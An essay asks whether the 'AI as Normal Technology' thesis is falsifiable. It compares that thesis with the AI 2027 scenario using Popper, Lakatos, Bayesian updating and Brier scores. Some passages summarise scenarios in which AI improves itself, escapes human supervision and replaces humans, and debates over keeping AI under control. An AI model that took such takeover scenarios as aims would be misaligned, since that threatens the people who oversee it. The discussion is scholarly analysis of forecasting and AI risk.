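# Is the "AI as Normal Technology" Thesis Unfalsifiable or a Moving Target?

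## What does the normal-technology thesis say, and who disputes it?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, set out their view of AI as a normal technology in April 2025. They expect AI to follow the path of electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies (those used in almost every line of work), and they expect people and institutions to stay in control of it. A normal technology can still have large effects. Electricity remade homes, factories and cities, but this took decades, which gave people time to adapt.

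The best-known opponents of this view wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that came out two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They think AI will probably match or exceed the best humans at nearly everything within about a decade. The normal-technology thesis names no dates or probabilities, and they complain that AI could therefore improve very fast without anyone having to admit that the thesis was wrong. A thesis is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it, and it is a moving target if its defenders later change it so that contrary evidence no longer counts against it. Whether either label fits depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor originally committed to.

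### The April 2025 essay

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool, not as anything like a human mind. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades". They also say people should continue to treat AI as a tool under their control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

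Anyone can check the thesis's description of AI now and its prediction later, but its prescription does not become false when people ignore it. Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life* (2025), reduced the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and so intelligent that it no longer fits the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will not abandon caution and take humans out of the loop. If they do and things go badly, the essay leaves room to conclude either that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong or that nobody listened to them.

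The essay has four parts, the first of which is about speed. Part II imagines a world with much more advanced AI, where a growing share of human jobs consists of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them in check. Part III covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend), and Part IV covers policy. The essay relies mainly on two arguments, which are largely independent, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025. On the economy, they argue that better AI will not by itself remove the barriers to its use. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals. Some readers have accepted the first argument and rejected the second.

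"AI as Normal Technology" does not try to predict what comes after the world described in its Part II. It argues that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but would have wasted effort trying to predict computers. The paper justifies this limit by rejecting "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will go from roughly human abilities to far greater ones in a very short time. If takeoff is slow, people will be able to predict the next stage when they are closer to it.

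### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades to unfold because technological change has four stages, each with its own speed limits. Invention is the development of new AI methods. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organization's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which a technology comes into regular use, and work, institutions and laws change around it.

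In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan followed one example through all four stages. It begins with large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce their own, including computer code. Researchers track progress at this stage with benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI. Narayanan says herding slows researchers down, because they crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, as they neglected neural networks for decades.

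A company then builds a language model into a code editor, the program in which developers write software. Benchmarks are no longer much help, because a model may solve most test problems and still fail too often for anyone to rely on it. The product's value depends on how much more people get done with it than without it, and measuring that requires a study of people at work.

Next, individuals start using the editor, and some make simple apps for themselves. Surveys can detect this. Progress at this stage is limited by the time people need to learn a new tool and their reluctance to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan's last stage is "extreme personalization", presumably a world in which people expect software made to order and the software business has rebuilt itself accordingly. A change on that scale should show up in economic statistics. It also can't happen until organizations,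 laws and norms adapt. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, whose owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged the factories around them.

The stages also feed back into one another, and this is the thesis's strongest argument against a sudden leap. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which a better car can drive in more conditions and so collects better data for the next version. That process took over two decades because each round required driving on real streets. Narayanan and Kapoor think most consequential work is more like driving than chess.

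The thesis has some support from medicine. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked highly accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This shows that laboratory tests can miss serious problems that appear in practice. But one bad product does not show that all advanced AI will spread slowly, and a sepsis predictor is much narrower than a language model.

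Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument for slow impact holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". A major advance at the invention stage therefore does not, on its own, count against their thesis. Evidence against it has to come from the stages after invention, where change is slower and harder to measure.

### A worldview or a set of predictions?

Two statements near the start of "AI as Normal Technology" are central to the dispute over whether its thesis can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they do not quantify probabilities, but say they aimed for predictions that would show "whether or not AI is behaving like normal technology". A few paragraphs later, in a note to readers, they describe the essay as having "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

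A prediction is easier to refute than a worldview because it eventually turns out true or false. A worldview, as the authors use the word, is a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, predictions and possibly values that support one another. If one of those predictions fails, someone who holds the worldview can drop that prediction and keep the rest. The introduction does not specify how many failures would be too many.

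Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is harder to test because they don't give probabilities. They say they are describing the median outcome, so events should move faster than they describe about half the time, even if their judgment is excellent. Without a range around the median, nobody can tell an ordinary miss from one that refutes the thesis.

The remark about not defending a proposition may be little more than an apology for not answering every objection, since the note to readers goes on to say that doing so would have made the essay several times longer. On this more charitable reading, the two sentences are compatible, because a worldview can produce checkable predictions, and this one does, on forecasting and persuasion among other things. But the essay still doesn't make clear how much its authors would count a failed prediction against their worldview.

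### *AI 2027* and the forecasters

*AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, is a detailed story about the next few years, written as a forecast. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger; Eli Lifland, a professional forecaster; Thomas Larsen; and Romeo Dean. They built the early part largely by extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. By March 2027, according to the summary in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (2025), the leading AI system is a superhuman programmer working at 30 times human speed. AI then takes over the work of improving AI, and the United States and China race for the lead. The ending depends on whether people manage to give the resulting systems human values, and if they fail, AI replaces humans.

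The year in the title was earlier than the authors' median estimates for the arrival of what the two camps now call strong AGI. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031.

People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in so many ways that they regularly argue past each other. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by the two camps published in Asterisk, defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as top humans can, and that does virtually everything humans do just as well, but faster and cheaper. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

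In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* estimated that a self-improvement loop would begin in two to ten years, which its authors called their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect very fast but continuous progress rather than a sudden jump. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts does little to change their view, because their scenario depends mostly on adoption by AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using AI, so few of the usual obstacles to adoption apply to them.

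Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system, and that a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They consider it a property of a system together with its surroundings, and think reaching it would take long contact with the real world. Both sides therefore accept the definition but disagree about what it would take to meet it.

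### The exchanges so far

Members of the two camps have debated each other often, and mostly cordially. The main dates are these:

- Early April 2025: the forecasters publish *AI 2027*.
- 15 April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish their essay. The timing is a coincidence; they had planned it around a symposium at the Knight Institute.
- 6 May 2025: Lifland and Kapoor debate in public at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. Kokotajlo also debates Kapoor and Narayanan, separately, in the months after the essay.
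- Mid-2025: the AI Futures Project publishes its rebuttal, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as Alexander's.
- July 2025: Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attend a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The participants look for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, fail to find any.
- 9 September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish their guide. They write that Alexander's rebuttal mostly talks past them, and decline to answer it point by point.
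- 12 November 2025: Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, among them Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, publish the joint statement.
- 6 May 2026: the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds the economic record consistent with the thesis but thinks AI's risks call for extraordinary government action.
- 21 May 2026: Kapoor and Narayanan answer Thompson in their newsletter, arguing that such action is costly and that societies should invest in withstanding harm instead.

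The proponents also planned to finish a book-length version of the thesis in late 2026, for publication in 2027.

### What policymakers need to know

Some policies make sense on either view. At the May 2025 debate, Lifland and Kapoor agreed that governments should require more openness about what AI models can do and should prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses. Whether other policies help or do damage depends on which view is right.

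If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is close, restricting powerful AI to a few companies looks attractive, since governments can watch a few companies more easily than thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan object in *AI as Normal Technology* that this concentrates power and creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model becomes a flaw in everything built on it. They favor resilience, a society's ability to take a shock and recover. Some of the measures they propose would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, would help if AI is normal but, by their own account, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

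US limits on advanced chip sales to China raise the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls widen the American lead by a few months at most, and they cite the AI Futures Project as conceding this. Those months could matter a great deal if AI transforms the world soon after a breakthrough, but they hardly matter if diffusion takes decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt the contested resilience measures cautiously and to be more ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. Governments can follow that advice only if they know beforehand what such a change would look like.

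## When is a view about the future impossible to refute?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought people should say in advance what would refute their theories. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) traced this idea to Vienna in 1919, when he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler immediately attributed it to inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience".

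Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain anything anyone did. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Sigmund Freud's theory could explain both men just as easily. Popper decided that the problem with these theories was that they always fit, which was what impressed their admirers.

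Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919. If the shift had definitely been absent, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and the more it forbids, the better. He also thought that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected something else.

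If AI transformed the economy within three years, that would contradict the normal-technology thesis. The thesis also predicts that AI's effects will be slow however fast AI methods improve, so rapid progress in the laboratory makes it possible to test that prediction. If methods had stagnated, slow effects would have been very little evidence for the thesis.

Popper's treatment of Freud also shows the risk of calling a view untestable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that Freud had said phobias in people with normal sexual lives would refute his theory of anxiety. Grünbaum thought Freud's theories were testable but poorly supported by the evidence.

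Popper would probably have criticized both sides of the AI debate. He distinguished conditional predictions (if X happens, Y will follow) from prophecies that Y will simply happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. The slow spread of electricity was a trend, and so is the rise in benchmark scores. Nobody can scientifically predict future discoveries either, which matters a great deal for forecasts about AI. Applied strictly, this reasoning rules out nearly all long-range forecasts about society, including ones that governments have to rely on, so a usable standard has to be more lenient.

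### Where to put the blame for a failed prediction

Even in physics, a failed prediction rarely settles whether a theory is false. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, pointed out that a theory makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work and what else is nearby. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs.

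The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Two of them, Adams and Leverrier, calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the orbit remained a puzzle until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

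Blaming an assumption was reasonable both times, but it was right only once. A defender of the normal-technology thesis would face the same choice if, say, productivity growth tripled by 2029. The thesis rules out such growth only when combined with the assumption that companies need many years to reorganize around a new tool. Logically, the defender could either give up the thesis or keep it and decide that companies reorganize faster than they used to.

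Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to overturn a theory, because the observation may itself be mistaken. This leaves it unclear how much contrary evidence a theory's defenders may explain away before they should give it up.

### Lakatos and the record of revisions

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher at the London School of Economics, observed in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that scientists "have thick skins" and do not abandon a theory merely because facts contradict it. Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it. Lakatos suspected that if Popper had asked Newtonians what would make them give up Newton's theory, some would have been as baffled as the Marxists Popper criticized. If he was right, a view should not be condemned just because the people who hold it cannot name a decisive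 test of it.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. A "protective belt" of disposable assumptions surrounds the core, and scientists adjust these when a prediction fails. Scientists do this in every programme, including Newton's, so the test is what the adjustments achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predicted, and some of those new predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only accommodate what people already know, or if its new predictions keep failing.

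Neptune is a good example of a progressive revision. Astronomers changed an assumption to save Newton's theory, but they could then use the new assumption to work out where to point a telescope. Edmond Halley likewise used the theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back on schedule after both men were dead. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which made bold early predictions, such as that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained why, but their explanations led to no successful new predictions.

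Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview looks a lot like what Lakatos called a research programme. Its core is that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, and its protective belt includes specific predictions about what AI will be able to do. Suppose that software companies rebuilt themselves around AI within two years, and a defender replied that software had always been an exception. By Lakatos's standard, that reply would be a weak defence by itself. It would be much stronger if it also predicted which industries would change next and which would not, and forecasters who had expected something different turned out to be wrong.

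Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a research programme. He thought a new programme could need decades to produce successful predictions, and that a degenerating one could recover. In his view, people may honestly stick with a failing programme as long as they keep its record public. This rule suits physicists, who can wait, better than a government that has to decide this year whether to restrict powerful AI models.

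### Four complaints that sound alike

People who call a view of the future unfalsifiable may have any of four faults in mind. The most serious is that the view rules nothing out, as Popper thought of Adler's theory. More time and better measurements would not help test such a view, because no result could contradict it.

Vagueness is a milder fault. Popper complained that astrologers make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. The claim "AI will take a long time to change the economy" is somewhat vague too, since it gives no timeframe or amount of change. Naming a quantity and a date would fix this.

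Some claims are precise but can't be tested for a long time. Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, published in 1543, implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over a year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838 because it was too small for earlier instruments to measure, but the theory was falsifiable all along. A forecast about the economy in 2060 is falsifiable too, but it is of little use to someone who must make a decision in 2027 and needs to know what the same view implies about 2028.

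The fourth fault is to revise a view to fit what has already happened. Popper, like Lakatos, thought Marx's followers had done this. To detect it, one has to compare the latest version of a theory with earlier versions and check what happened in between. The latest version alone won't reveal the fault, because it may be clear and fit the evidence very well.

These faults can make one another worse. If a claim is vague, its author can revise it and say, perhaps sincerely, that the new version is what they meant all along. A distant test date leaves plenty of time for such revisions.

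The labels "unfalsifiable" and "moving target" are hard to apply to the same claim. Defenders never need to change a claim that no evidence could contradict, so if they did change it to escape contrary evidence, the original claim was falsifiable. A critic who uses both labels has to apply them to different parts of the thesis, or argue that a testable thesis became untestable, as Popper argued about Marxism.

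### Evidence that counts by degrees

Forecasters seldom call an outcome of AI certain or impossible, so evidence will usually make a view more or less likely without settling whether it is true. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of this change. The new probability of each view is its initial probability multiplied by the probability of what happened if that view were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the views.

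Suppose that either a slow view or a fast view of AI is right, and that each starts with a 50% probability. All the numbers here are illustrative, and neither camp has endorsed them. The first piece of evidence is that AI saturates the leading benchmarks, meaning that it scores so close to the maximum that the tests stop being informative. This has a 90% probability if the slow view is right and 95% if the fast view is right. If it happens, the slow view's probability falls to (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 49%.

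Suppose instead that the evidence is whether strong AGI arrives by 2030, which has a probability of 2% on the slow view and 50% on the fast view. The table shows each possible result, starting from 50% every time.

| What happens | Probability on the slow view | Probability on the fast view | New probability of the slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates the benchmarks | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| AI does not saturate them | 10% | 5% | 67% |
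| Strong AGI arrives by 2030 | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Strong AGI does not arrive by 2030 | 98% | 50% | 66% |

Benchmark saturation, however impressive, barely helps decide between the two views because it was likely under both. The arrival of strong AGI by 2030 would be much stronger evidence, since it is 25 times as probable under the fast view as under the normal-technology view. If strong AGI doesn't arrive by then, that would favor the normal-technology view by only about 2 to 1, because arrival by 2030 was never certain under the fast view.

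Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent observations like the benchmark result would lower the probability of the slow view from 50% to about 37%. But benchmark results are not independent, because a better model tends to do better on many benchmarks at once. The tenth saturated benchmark therefore adds much less evidence than the first.

The calculation also assumes that no third view is possible. Someone who thought AI was a passing fad would also expect no strong AGI by 2030, so its absence would support that view just as it would support the slow view. Evidence against the forecasters is therefore not necessarily evidence that AI is a normal technology. Separating that thesis from the fad view would require evidence about something on which they differ, such as whether AI eventually has large effects on how people work.

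### When a view gives no probabilities

Without the slow view's 2%, nobody can fill in the last two rows of the table. If the missing number is *p* and strong AGI arrives by 2030, the new probability of the slow view is *p* ÷ (*p* + 0.5). If *p* was 2%, the slow view falls to 4%. If *p* was 20%, it falls only to 29%, and if *p* was 50%, it does not fall at all. The same event could greatly weaken the view or not weaken it at all, and its defenders could choose *p* afterwards.

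A critic can make up a value for *p*, but would then be testing their own version of the view. The AI Futures Project similarly had to guess how long Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to stay normal. It inferred another 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and admitted that this was only a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason for withholding some numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an article in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, criticizes estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. They think a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, such as poker players have, and they say AI risk has neither. This objection is reasonable for human extinction but less persuasive for productivity growth or the spread of new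 tools at work, for which economists have long records.

A view also doesn't need an exact number to be testable, since a rough limit is often enough. If the slow view said only that strong AGI by 2030 was less than 10% likely, its arrival would leave that view with a probability of no more than about 17%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET policy brief, Lohn (2026) makes the related suggestion that people who assess AI risks should use other ways of expressing uncertainty besides probabilities.

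### Scoring forecasts

Once people give probabilities, someone has to judge how good they were. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, saw that forecasters could game the scoring systems of the time by predicting something other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that gives them no reason to do this. The version people now use for yes-or-no questions takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. A forecaster's Brier score is the average of these squares over all questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Brier's original version gives numbers twice as large.

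The 2% forecast can score much better or much worse than the 50% forecast because it is more confident. If strong AGI arrives by 2030, the 2% forecast scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the 50% forecast scores 0.25. If it doesn't arrive by then, the 2% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 50% forecast again scores 0.25.

Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that rain is 70% likely. Lower scores are better, and her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70% but 0.30 if she says 100% to sound bold.

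A single miss isn't a refutation under this score. A forecaster who gives 2% to each of fifty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen, but if five happen, bad luck is no longer a good explanation. One surprise can still matter a great deal if it was likely under a rival view, as the fall from 50% to 4% shows, but how much it matters depends on one's initial confidence. Someone who started out 90% confident in the slow view would still give it about 26% after strong AGI arrived.

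It takes many forecasts to tell whether someone's probabilities are accurate. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed, and rain came only about half the time when forecasters had put its chance at 80% or more. One day's weather could not have shown that they were overconfident. Whether strong AGI arrives by 2030 will likewise give each side of the AI debate only one result. A proper track record would have to come from many smaller questions with earlier dates, such as how many hours a week people will use AI at work by the end of next year.

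## Why do forecasters say the view cannot be tested, and what do its authors reply?

The AI Futures Project wrote in its 2025 rebuttal that it had been unable to get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a timeline. It wanted a probability that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society) would arrive by a given year. The group complains that it can't tell how far off Narayanan and Kapoor think such AI is. This is closer to a charge of vagueness, and the rebuttal never calls the thesis unfalsifiable.

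Other critics complain that the thesis, once Narayanan and Kapoor have explained it, claims too little for anyone to disagree with. This is more serious than the charge of vagueness, because a truism, unlike a vague claim, can't turn out to be wrong.

### The missing dates

The forecasters guessed 50 to 100 years, roughly the gap between industrialization and electrification, depending on when one dates each. They did not know whether Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI might stay normal for as little as 25 years or as long as 200.

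The difference matters for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor would leave planning for the next stage until it is closer, but the AI Futures Project objects that even a distant crisis can require early preparation. Its examples are climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing, all of which would be easier to deal with now if an earlier generation had started working on them. A government would prepare differently for something 25 years away than for something 200 years away, and the thesis doesn't help it decide which to prepare for.

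In a June 2025 podcast debate, Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), Kokotajlo asked Narayanan where a scenario he wrote himself would diverge from *AI 2027*. Narayanan answered that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025, and would then change gradually, over decades. Kokotajlo replied that he also expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In his scenario, AI improves enormously that year inside the companies that make it, but the economy doesn't change until 2028, so an ordinary-looking 2027 would be consistent with both views.

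Narayanan gave more useful answers later in the debate. He did not expect large-scale job replacement by 2030, though he thought some occupations might lose many jobs. Kokotajlo thought that by 2030 there would probably be a network of automated mines, factories and data centers that could keep growing without people. Narayanan also said that if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, he and Kapoor would be "massively wrong on the timelines". In the joint statement in Asterisk that November, Narayanan and Kapoor expected that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

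So the thesis comes with some dates, but they leave a wide range of intermediate outcomes unsettled. Suppose that in 2036 AI does a third of all office work without supervision. That would be much slower progress than Kokotajlo expects and probably faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but none of these statements settles whether it would count against the thesis.

### Scenarios and worldviews

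In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters ask them what the world will look like in 2027, then push them to consider 2035 or 2045, and see their lack of concrete scenarios as a deficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the forecasters' worldview, and that they are concrete where they think they can be.

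Narayanan and Kapoor resist scenarios because they think AI's effects on society depend so much on human choice. In their view, institutions and politics make very different futures possible, including the one in *AI 2027*, so forecasting AI's abilities isn't enough to forecast its effects. In the debate, Narayanan said that any single scenario would be one sample from a very broad range.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay is a small sample, but it fits their claim that it is easier to predict what AI will be able to do than how it will affect society.

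But the AI Futures Project had asked for a probability and a year, which require far less detail than a scenario. Someone can refuse to write a scenario for 2045 and still say how surprising mass unemployment by then would be. Kokotajlo also doesn't think a scenario has to be a confident prediction. He told Narayanan that his team knew the future could branch in many ways and chose one path so that people would have something definite to discuss.

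Human choice makes forecasting harder but not meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor could give the kind of conditional prediction that Popper favored, such as how many jobs AI will replace by 2040 if governments don't subsidize it heavily, and their answer could be a wide range. Lifland came closer to this when he debated Kapoor in May 2025. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, he conceded that Kapoor's slower path was plausible but thought it much more likely that rapid progress would continue. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, but they don't say how likely they think that is.

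Their emphasis on choice also makes it hard to tell when they are predicting and when they are giving advice. In the podcast debate, Kokotajlo compared advanced AI to an alien species, slightly better than the best humans at everything, whose population doubles every six months. Narayanan replied that letting AI become anything like that was "a choice that we will not make", and immediately added that it was at least a choice people don't have to make. If people did make that choice, his first remark would be a false prediction, but his second would still be true.

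Narayanan supports the prediction with the case of Air Canada, whose simple website chatbot gave a customer wrong information that cost him money. The customer sued, and the airline had to pay. Narayanan thinks the fear of such lawsuits will force companies to find ways to control AI before they trust it with serious work, and that in most fields leaving it unsupervised would make them only a little more efficient. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI is powerful enough, the gains from leaving it unsupervised will often be massive, and that a president afraid of losing to China will override anyone who urges caution.

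Narayanan's prediction about how liability affects companies can be tested. It will have failed if most large companies and government agencies hand important decisions to unsupervised AI, even though he advised them not to.

### Can anyone put a number on AI risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to probability estimates for AI catastrophes because the estimates are based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also distinguish speculative risks from other risks. A risk is speculative if its true level may be zero and further research could show whether it is.

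"AI as Normal Technology" uses the asteroid YR4 as an example of a speculative risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. The paper treats nuclear war differently, because a 10% estimate of its risk over the next decade would mostly reflect how unpredictable history is, and more data probably wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. The paper puts catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid, because the arguments for it rest on assumptions that research may show to be false.

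The AI Futures Project answers that nobody has a solid number for nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. An estimate can start from the historical record, which contains one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but an estimate based only on that record would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war. Forecasters have to adjust the estimate using their own judgment, and the AI Futures Project thinks they can do the same for AI.

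This is a good argument against a sharp line between the two kinds of risk, but it is weaker against the claim that estimates of AI risk are especially unreliable. The host of the June 2025 debate said that experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ran from 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to about 100%, for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is a factor of about 10,000. Comparing these extremes with the middle half of the estimates for nuclear war is unfair, but it does suggest that the disagreement over AI is much larger. The AI Futures Project admits that AI is the harder case, and calls this a difference of degree.

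The project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inconsistency. Both men take seriously the risk that AI might erode social trust, which also lacks a precise model. If governments need a grounded probability before acting on a risk, they shouldn't act on this one either.

The AI Futures Project's last objection draws on the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups who disagreed about the new virus. The "growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and expected the growth to continue. The "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. Cowen wasn't sure who was right. The project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the base-raters, and that uncertainty about the size of a risk is no reason to act as if it were zero. It concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910,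 came to nothing. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly told governments to set speculative risks aside, and that it is inferring this advice from what they wrote.

### An "almost tautological" thesis

The evidence for the charge that the thesis is empty comes mainly from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. In the guide, they restate its core as the claim that a long causal chain connects improvements in AI to changes in society. They say that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it, and that this gives people many chances to shape the results.

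The thesis's authors say its core is this causal framework, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have", and that anyone who shares the framework subscribes to the thesis. They recognize that this makes the thesis seem "almost tautological" to many readers, and they call it "a very weak claim". They think it is still worth stating because it contradicts the superintelligence worldview, which seems just as obvious to its adherents.

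This defense is risky because, if the thesis isn't about any specific impacts, it is hard to see how any specific impact could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", because the parts of their view depend on one another. But then a failed prediction about impacts should cast doubt on the framework too.

When OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, many people were disappointed, and interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they might have misunderstood the essay, because its argument never depended on AI ceasing to improve. They therefore rule out both a disappointing model and "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" as evidence for or against it.

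Narayanan and Kapoor even thought GPT-5 was a success of a kind, and a good example of a company doing the slow work of turning models into useful products. Almost a year before GPT-5, OpenAI had released "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before they answer, yet fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. GPT-5 chose automatically between a quick answer and a longer one, which got far more people to use the reasoning ability.

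Narayanan and Kapoor turned down evidence that seemed to favor them, which Adler, in Popper's account, never did. This is a reason to doubt that they have made their view safe from refutation, though it may look that way because neither good nor bad news about AI can affect it. It is also reasonable to ignore some kinds of news. If someone claims that a narrow bridge limits how many cars can reach an island each hour, neither a faster car nor a disappointing one gives any reason to doubt the claim. The claim is still falsifiable, because it would be wrong if traffic to the island doubled while the bridge stayed the same.

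### A truism or the wrong word?

Around September 2026, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticized the thesis as empty, arguing that any version that is still viable either is a truism or stretches the word "normal". Other critics had already made one or the other of these objections.

The May 2026 LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that part of the thesis is true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will become more intelligent than people who use AI. The essay's author objects that every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people too, so people can never fall behind.

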